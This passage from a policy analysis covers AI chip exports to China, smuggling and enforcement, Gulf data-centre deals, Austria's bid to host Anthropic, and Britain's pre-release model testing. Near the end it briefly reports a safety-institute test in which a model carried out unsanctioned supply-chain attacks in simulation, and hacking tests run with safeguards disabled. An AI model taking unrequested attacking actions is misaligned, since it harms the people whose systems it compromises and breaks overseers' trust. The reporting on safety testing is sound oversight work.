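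- The buyer must screen its own customers so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States.

These conditions deal with military use, leakage and American supply. They don't require the buyer to test the models it trains, so even perfect enforcement would do little to make Chinese models safer.

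From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). BIS approved about a quarter of the chips requested, so it was not granting requests automatically, although some of the requests may have overlapped.

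The choice of buyers is harder to defend. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received approvals for 272,000 chips, 31 per cent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), questioned whether there had been any serious security review. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that BIS gave permission to assemble H200 servers to a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Nvidia says its licences had strict conditions and limited volumes.

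Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved, partly because Beijing set its own limits. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China let chips in one application at a time, and that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which still presumes denial of licenses for Chinese-owned companies outside China. Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but American export law counts it as part of China.

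Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $27,000 each, that would be roughly 90,000 chips.

### Did Washington trade security for money?

Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, describes how Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, settled the US government's share of the proceeds from H200 sales to China. Trump asked for 50 per cent. Huang suggested 15 per cent, the share that Nvidia and AMD had agreed in August 2025 to pay on weaker chips. Trump decided on 25 per cent and Huang accepted.

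Collecting the money was legally difficult because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) cites Representative Gregory Meeks, who says Nvidia's general counsel had warned that a direct payment lacked a legal basis. The administration then devised a 25 per cent tariff on imported chips. An H200 made in Taiwan incurs the tariff when it enters the United States, and then goes to China. The testing rule supports this arrangement because it requires the chips to pass through the United States.

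Nvidia's H20 chip is the clearest case of money replacing a security restriction. In April 2025 the administration considered it too sensitive to sell to China without a licence. By August Nvidia could sell the same chip there if it gave the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. But money may not have been the main reason for the reversal. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked it to a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. If that deal was the main reason, China used its control over an essential input to loosen an American restriction, and the US government then charged Nvidia for the resulting sales.

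The answer is less clear for the H200. BIS imposed security conditions, some of them fairly demanding. But Trump announced the permission and the price before BIS published those conditions, and reports of hurried approvals suggest that officials had little freedom to refuse.

A percentage fee is also badly suited to protecting security. Suppose a sale brings in $100, of which $60 is profit for Nvidia before the fee, and does $80 of harm to American security. The country loses $20 overall, but Nvidia still makes $35 after paying the government $25, so both sides of the licence negotiation can report a gain. The fee is the same whether the buyer runs a hospital or designs missiles, and it would prevent a dangerous sale only if Nvidia's profit on that sale were smaller than the fee.

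The fee also gives the government a reason to permit more sales. A 25 per cent fee on one quarter's licensed sales of $2.4 billion comes to $600 million, more than twice the annual budget of BIS. Nvidia has even more at stake. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) puts the cost of the company's campaign at $10 million, less than half a per cent of those sales. But the fee might also make the government keener to catch smugglers, because it collects nothing on smuggled chips.

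Congress has tried to limit the president's discretion. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a licensing bill that the White House opposed, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill would give Congress a chance to block chip sales, somewhat as it can with arms sales.

### Is dependence on American chips a form of leverage?

The administration argues that selling chips can give Washington more power over China than refusing to. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei and other Chinese chip makers get fewer customers and less money to improve their chips. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Huang (2026) likewise told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

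This argument is reasonable for future purchases, since a threat to withhold next year's chips could matter a good deal to a company that has built everything around Nvidia's software. But the threat gives Washington little control over chips that have already arrived, because they keep working. Even while the buyer is dependent, it can use them to train the models that the controls were supposed to delay. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House committee, who thinks China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely.

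Beijing seems to accept the administration's reasoning, since it limits purchases to protect its own chip makers. As long as those limits remain, Washington can't get much leverage from selling. The policy might work better on companies in countries with no chip industry to protect.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because smuggled chips cannot be counted directly, so such estimates start from reported deals and make assumptions about unreported ones.

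The Financial Times used contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips that reached China in the three months after the halt on H20 sales. Sellers charged about 50 per cent more than the American price for the newest chips.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives a much larger figure, citing data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis which indicate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. They presumably arrived over several years, so the figure needn't conflict with the estimate for 2024. If the figure is right, China has obtained far more of its advanced chips through smuggling than through the new licences.

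Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told senators he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and said no company could stop smuggling alone. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*.

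#### Who gets caught

Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In December 2025 they announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some with false labels. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Trump permitted H200 sales on the same day, which could reasonably raise doubts about how dangerous the chips were.

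In March 2026 New York prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men. The indictment alleges that they sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia, which sent many of them on to China, and used dummy servers to fool inspectors. At least $510 million of equipment allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. If the allegations are true, investigators can eventually find a large and fairly sophisticated scheme, but they found this one only after the chips had reached China.

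The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has fewer than 600 staff to cover all controlled exports, not just chips. Congress raised the bureau's budget from $191 million to $235 million for 2026. In 2025, one BIS officer covered the whole of South-East Asia and Australasia.

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much enforcement would deter smuggling. Suppose a smuggler buys chips for $1 million and can sell them in China for $1.5 million. If BIS catches the smuggler, seizes the chips and collects a penalty of twice their value, the smuggler loses $3 million. Smuggling then becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in seven. If the smuggler uses a shell company that never pays the fine, the chance has to exceed one in three.

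Actual seizures look well below this. At $25,000 each, the 140,000 chips estimated for 2024 would be worth $3.5 billion, and the $50 million seized in Texas is 1.4 per cent of that. The comparison is crude, because it covers only one case and the years don't quite match. It also leaves out prison, which may deter people more than fines do because a shell company can't go to prison in their place.

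### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting them in countries such as Malaysia. In its May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies in any country. A data centre that was not Chinese-owned could still rent its chips to those companies.

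A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is the capacity of about 760 H200s, a small fraction of what frontier training takes. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Existing providers have ninety days to get a licence or cut off the customers.

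According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. The United Arab Emirates benefits even more, because its government and approved companies have not needed licences since July (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

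The rule is already affecting business. SemiAnalysis is tracking $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud contracts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models at home and serve customers from abroad. Training in China might be worse for safety, because American officials can at least question the operator of a foreign data centre.

Oddly, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The bureau, which is responsible for enforcing the rule, may not have wanted it in this form.

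### Could chips report where they are?

A chip can show roughly where it is by how quickly it answers a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there can't answer a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem closer only by stealing the secret key that identifies it.

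The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required some form of location check on exported AI chips within six months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since advanced it. In a committee statement, Mast argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident they won't end up with the Chinese military. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already help detect smuggling, but Nvidia introduced it as an optional service, and smugglers are unlikely to install it.

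Location checks would be a much cheaper way to find missing chips than sending an officer to count servers. They wouldn't reveal who was renting a chip, and they could deter foreign customers, who might reasonably suspect that a chip that reports its location could later switch itself off. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and mentioned American proposals for tracking.

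### Do controls create substitutes? The case of satellites

In the 1990s two American satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches. Members of Congress feared that the help had also improved Chinese missiles. A law that took effect in March 1999 put commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the strict rules for weapons exports.

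The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with a satellite it advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning it had no American parts that needed an ITAR licence. China bought several and launched them on its own rockets. In that sense the controls did create a substitute.

How much the rules cost American companies is less certain. In one widely quoted comparison, the American share of commercial satellite-making fell from an average of 83 per cent in the late 1990s to 50 per cent by 2008. But the late 1990s were unusual, because American companies were building large satellite networks for mobile phones, and the telecoms crash then ended the boom. Countries also typically ordered only about twenty large commercial satellites a year, so each order moved the market share by about five percentage points. A government survey of American space companies found a smaller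 effect. The companies attributed about $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to ITAR between 2003 and 2006, and they had no reason to underestimate their losses, since they disliked the rules.

American investigators also found that some of the substitute satellites, sold as "ITAR-free", contained controlled American components, and the parts maker Aeroflex agreed in 2013 to pay $8 million over export violations. Thales Alenia stopped selling satellites under that label. Congress relaxed the controls for most countries the same year but kept the ban on exports to China.

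Europe already had capable satellite makers in 1999, and they only had to replace some American parts. China has had a harder task with AI chips because export controls also keep it from getting the best manufacturing machines. But China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, and it restricted purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington allowed them. American controls have probably sped up China's shift to its own chips, but relaxing them doesn't seem to stop it.

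### What this means for a state trying to stop a deal

A home state should find it fairly easy to stop a well-known company from dealing openly with a rival government. Stopping the rival from getting chips some other way is much harder, and the rival can use those chips to make a developer an offer.

Export controls weaken that offer even when some chips get through, because smuggled chips cost more. In the earlier bargaining example, the rival's deal was worth 8 to a developer and its conditions cost 1, so the home state could impose conditions costing up to 3. Suppose the rival's whole offer is computing power. If it pays smugglers 50 per cent extra, the same budget buys computing power worth only 5.3, and the home state's limit rises to 5.7. If it can buy the chips legally and pays the full 25 per cent fee, its offer is worth 6.4 and the limit is 4.6.

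On these numbers, selling licences gives up some of the leverage that even a badly enforced ban provides. But the result depends on how many chips the rival can get. A low, well-enforced cap on legal sales could do less damage than a ban that lets smugglers bring in a million chips, if the legal sales replaced smuggled chips instead of adding to them.

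## What do countries obtain by offering power, capital and a new home?

Countries that compete for AI developers have mostly obtained data centres and the chips to fill them, and have gained much less say over the models. The biggest offers have come from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have cash, land and cheap energy but need US permission to import the best chips. In June 2026, Austria proposed that Europe give Anthropic a new home.

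### Why G42 dropped Huawei

G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, used to buy equipment from Huawei, which makes telecoms gear and China's best-known AI chips. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced chips to the Gulf, and American officials were already worried about G42's Chinese ties. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides".

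Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and remove its remaining Chinese equipment, under security terms that the US and UAE governments helped negotiate.

G42 probably broke with Chinese hardware because it needed American chips and Huawei had nothing as good to sell. Microsoft's money can't have been the main attraction, since Abu Dhabi's state funds manage more than a trillion dollars and G42 had announced the break before Microsoft invested. The break also made it harder for G42 to later threaten to buy from Huawei.

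### What the Emirates promised, and what they got

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the U.S. and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles. Under the terms described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. The Emirates would stop chips from leaking to other countries and tighten checks on customers. The computing power would go only to the big American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers.

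Press reports at the time said the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The Emirates also promised to match their investment at home with investment in American data centres. So they would pay for computing power in both Abu Dhabi and the United States, and American companies would use most of it.

Washington released the chips slowly. The first licences under the agreement came in October 2025 and covered American companies in the Emirates. In November the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

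In July 2026 the Emirates got much better terms, with a licence exemption for their government and a list of approved companies. No other Middle Eastern state has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). The Commerce Department still has to approve each recipient by name, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, though some press accounts made the new terms sound like the end of controls.

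*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) requires two Emirati AI companies on its list to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. They are apparently G42 and its cloud business, Core42, the two Emirati companies named as approved in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). G42 is the AI champion of Abu Dhabi, which set out to bring American AI to the Gulf.

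### How much had they built by late 2026?

By early December 2026, builders had finished two buildings that will provide the campus's first 200 megawatts, four per cent of the planned five gigawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Engineers were starting to test the equipment. American companies also had chips elsewhere in the country. By its count in November 2025, Microsoft had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and had licences for 60,400 more.

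Saudi Arabia is further behind its plans. Humain said in November 2025 that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and on the same day got permission for up to 35,000. In October 2026 it announced a project of about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts, to begin by the end of the year (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). An unnamed American customer will take 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain is already serving customers with some newer systems, which use AMD's MI355X chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

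Humain's figures work out to about three kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi could power roughly 64,000 chips, about 13% of the 500,000 a year in the original reports.

War has also made the Gulf a less attractive place to build. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. The next month Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, OpenAI's part of the campus, as a target. A host that offers cheap power may therefore have to pay for air defences too. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the Emirates have since been redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

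### Who has leverage over whom?

Washington gained the most from the first round. It got Huawei out of G42, kept most of the computing power for American companies and secured promises of investment in the United States. The developers also benefited, because they could expand without raising all the capital themselves.

The July rule gave up some of that leverage. Officials can ask for something new each time a company applies for a licence, but approved companies no longer have to apply. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room to debate such exports. Washington can still remove a company from the list, though that would only stop future deliveries.

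The obsolescing bargain probably won't help the Emirates much, because an Emirati company is building the sites, while the chips and models come from America. The Emirates also rely on American forces to help protect the sites. They could make it difficult for American tenants to operate, but would probably lose more than the tenants would.

Washington has used its leverage mainly to keep chips away from China. The announced terms, like those of the H200 licences for China, don't require anyone to test the models that run on the chips. That may be reasonable if theft and diversion are the most urgent risks.

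The American government said it made the July change because the Emirates had helped in the war against Iran, are America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and invest heavily in the United States. The rule puts that investment at over $1 trillion, but Semafor describes a similar sum as only pledged. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the Emirates reaffirmed their promise of matching investment.

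Senator Elizabeth Warren suspects another motive. She says the Emirati royal behind G42 secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Nobody has shown that this purchase influenced the rule. But a business tie between the president's family and someone who wants an export exemption is still a problem, because a private payment wouldn't make the public any safer.

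### Could the Gulf use Huawei's chips instead?

Huawei's chips are so far a poor substitute for Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, the centre of Huawei's 2026 roadmap, should perform about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second. That gives it a score of about 8,000 on the measure used in American export rules, half the score of Nvidia's H200 and less than a quarter of the Blackwell B200's.

A buyer can make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips from the previous generation. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system but used nearly four times as much electricity. A Gulf state with cheap gas and solar power might be able to accept the higher electricity use.

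Supply is a harder problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the American export control chief, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Even if his estimate was far too low, Huawei couldn't have matched an American offer of 500,000 better chips a year to the Emirates alone.

Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered small numbers of older chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand without closing a sale, and that the Emirates had shown no interest. In May 2025, just after the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would deploy 3,000 Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the statement a day later. So Washington can make a rival's offer less attractive by threatening the buyer, as well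 as by improving its own offer.

### Chinese models on American chips

Chinese open-weight models are a much better alternative than Chinese chips. The best are some months behind the leading American models but good enough for many government services.

The Gulf states already use open models. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on one of Alibaba's open models. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has used DeepSeek. At a conference in May 2025, G42's technology chief, Kiril Evtimov, recommended open models for some government work. "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," he said, as quoted in Schwartz (2025), *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*.

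A country with American chips and a Chinese model still depends on the American government for more chips, but it depends much less on any American developer. If OpenAI or Anthropic refused to let a Gulf ministry use its model for mass surveillance, the ministry could run an open model on the same kind of hardware. Exporting chips can therefore weaken developers' power to limit how a customer uses AI, even while it increases the American government's influence over that customer.

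Gulf governments probably haven't used these alternatives to soften American terms. American officials, especially David Sacks, have argued that Huawei would fill any gap that American companies left. But the Emirates had wanted easier access for years and got it after helping in a war and promising a great deal of investment. The timing fits those events better than it fits any advance by Huawei. Emirati negotiators may have mentioned China in private, but they wouldn't have needed to say much because Washington was already worried about it.

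### When does the host of a new factory benefit?

American states have used subsidies to compete for factories for decades. In *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar found that the average subsidy for a particular company was $178 million for about 1,500 promised jobs, or nearly $120,000 per job. Employment in the company's own industry rose by about the promised amount, but they found no strong evidence that the subsidies produced wider economic growth.

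In a later paper, *Bidding for Firms*, Slattery models these contests as auctions. Competition can send a factory to a place that values it more, but the company keeps most of the gain. Suppose one town values a factory at $200 million, another values it at $150 million, and the company likes both equally. The first town has to pay about $150 million to win, so it keeps about $50 million of the benefit. If a third town values the factory at $195 million, the winner keeps about $5 million.

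A town does better if it has something the others can't offer. If the company would earn $40 million more in the first town, perhaps because its suppliers are there, that town can beat the $150 million bid with $110 million and keep $90 million.

Amazon's search for a second headquarters had a similar result. The company received 238 proposals, including one worth about $7 billion from New Jersey. It chose a site in Virginia largely because the area had so many skilled workers, even though Virginia offered much less, around $573 million for 25,000 jobs. In 2018 the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed the research on such incentives and concluded that they change the decisions of between 2 and 25 per cent of the companies that receive them.

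Some evidence is more encouraging for hosts. In 2010 Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti compared counties that won large factories with the runners-up. Five years after the opening, existing factories were about 12 per cent more productive in the winning counties than in the losing ones. But these gains seem to depend on workers and ideas moving between nearby companies. A data centre employs few people once it is running, and the models it runs may come from California, so a host would probably gain less.

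A government also risks less if it pays only after a company delivers. Wisconsin promised the electronics maker Foxconn almost $3 billion in 2017 for a factory with up to 13,000 jobs, but Foxconn built far less. The state had tied its payments to jobs and investment, so it could cut the maximum to $80 million in 2021, but local governments had already spent heavily on land and roads. Microsoft later bought much of the site for AI data centres.

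A government that wants safety conditions could copy the state's approach by releasing electricity or tax relief in stages, each time a developer passed a security inspection or let outside testers in. Rival hosts might still offer similar benefits with weaker conditions, so this would work best for a host with something scarce, such as a large power supply that is ready now.

### Europe offers Anthropic a home

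Austria proposed that Europe host Anthropic after Washington barred foreigners from the company's best models. On 28 June 2026 it released a letter from Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Pröll wanted the EU to explore Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" in Europe, and offered legal certainty, market access, capital and suitable values. According to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*, he didn't say how this could be done and admitted that people would be sceptical.

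In March, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the German politician Matthias Mieves had already suggested offering Anthropic a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, a group of European investors, and a guaranteed partnership with European governments. DW's *AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the chance of success was low and that he wanted Europe to "think much bigger". Neither proposal included a sum of money or a supply of computing power, so Anthropic had little to compare with staying where it was.

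Anthropic gave no immediate reply to Austria. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that, at a European Parliament hearing in July, the company's representative said it would keep cooperating with the American government to find a predictable system for customers abroad. Members were already annoyed that Anthropic had sent a technical employee instead of its head of public policy. Before Austria's letter, Virkkunen had made a more modest request, asking Washington to cooperate with a trusted partner on powerful models (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

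The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls Austria's plan unrealistic, partly because Washington would probably retaliate. It also argues that Europe has some leverage without relocating any company, since American developers need European revenue to pay for training. That seems right, and this leverage costs much less than buying a company.

#### What a real move would take

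Anthropic would probably need an export licence to send its weights to a European headquarters, and the government it was trying to escape could refuse to grant one.

The staff would be easier to move, at least legally, although American export law also covers some of the technical knowledge they would take with them. Anthropic can hire abroad without relocating. It has taken London office space for 800 people, about four times its headcount there (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*).

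Anthropic would also have to replace an enormous amount of computing power. A single one-gigawatt data centre would use up about a sixth of the money the EU hopes to raise for AI. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told DW that Anthropic's main investors include Amazon and Google, and that leaving American clouds and capital markets could endanger its contracts and cash.

Ownership is another obstacle. Under American tax law, if a company moves its headquarters abroad and its old shareholders still own 80 per cent or more of it, the United States keeps taxing it as an American company. To bring that share below 80 per cent, European investors would have had to buy more than a fifth of Anthropic, which would have cost about $76 billion at its March valuation of $380 billion. Some tax penalties would apply even then.

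Moving would almost certainly have harmed Anthropic more than Austria's proposal would have benefited it, so the proposal didn't really help the company bargain with Washington. Abbou's own suggestion, a joint laboratory in Europe, is more practical. It might keep researchers there, but it wouldn't give European governments control over Anthropic's models.

### Have countries weakened AI rules to attract investment?

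Several governments have changed their laws to attract data centres, and the clearest cases concern tax and jurisdiction. India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let some data centres in the country operate under another country's law. That could attract a government or company that distrusts Saudi courts, but Saudi Arabia would give up some power to regulate what happens inside them.

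Britain is a more doubtful case. In 2024 the government promised a law on the most powerful AI models, then put it off. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In September 2025 American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain. The link between the delay and the investment rests on unnamed sources, and the companies had other reasons to come, including London's researchers.

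The European Union has also amended its AI Act. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, saying that the technical standards weren't ready and that companies needed simpler rules. It hoped to make Europe more competitive, which is a broader aim than winning a particular investor.

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them away, but these warnings are weak evidence until a company leaves. In August 2024 OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote that SB 1047, a proposed California safety law, could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, though they might have reacted differently to the stricter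 SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms.

Weakening a safety rule is also a clumsier way to bid than paying a subsidy, which a government can give to one company and stop if that company breaks its promises. Repealing a rule usually helps every developer in the market, including those that never build anything there, and the rule may be hard to restore once developers rely on its absence.

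## Can governments abroad still insist on safety tests?

A government with no authority over an American developer can still try to get the developer's models tested. Britain asks developers to let it test their models before release. The European Union makes safety work a legal condition of selling models in its market. Britain's approach seems to have produced more testing so far, but a White House request interrupted it in September 2026. The EU's powers depend less on American goodwill, though by early December the EU had used them on OpenAI and Anthropic only to ask for information.

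### How Britain gets models to test

Britain set up the AI Security Institute, part of its science ministry, in 2023. Its staff try to find out what harm people could do with a new model and whether the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

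The institute can't legally compel a developer to share a model. Developers have cooperated anyway, probably because they get expert testing and some credibility with governments. But Britain has little leverage if a developer changes its mind, or if someone with more power over the developer objects. It also can't block a release if the model does badly in testing.

### The White House steps in

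In early September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. The model was Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to add others. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

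On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official who explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Stan, the official also told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models.

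That is a reasonable argument for delaying a public release, but a weaker one for keeping the model from a small team of testers in an allied government, who might find a problem the Americans missed. Making the British wait could also defeat the purpose of their tests. If the American review takes 30 days and the developer launches the model as soon as the review ends, British testers can't report a problem before the public has it.

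It's unclear when the White House first made its request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which would mean it came at least two weeks before the Politico report. The request may also have had exceptions. On 28 September the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described tests the institute had run on that OpenAI model before its public release. Either the tests came before the request or OpenAI had permission to share the model.

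### How Britain got its access back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which fits the time since Politico's story. The gap was longer for Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos 5.1, which the institute had already missed by 9 September.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles that brought ministers and technology executives together. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) treats the reversal as part of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Two days earlier, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

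Britain did better in October than in June, when it failed to get an exemption from the export order. But it was also asking for less. In June it wanted access for users across the whole country, whereas in October it wanted access only for a few government testers. Britain may have succeeded because this smaller request was easy for Washington to grant, which would not help it much in securing a condition that American officials or developers strongly disliked.

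Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but he also warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

### What access does Britain have in December 2026?

The institute is again testing models from both companies. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November safety report on those two models, which has a section on the institute's testing. Anthropic normally publishes such a report when it releases a model, so at least some of this testing probably happened before the release.

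On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest hacking test, a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards off, which an ordinary customer couldn't do. It expects to test other developers' models too.

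The October reversal also included Google DeepMind's unreleased models, according to the Telegraph. So the institute has privileged access to models from the leading American developers, but still has no right to it. Anthropic or OpenAI could stop cooperating at any time, and the White House could ask them to.

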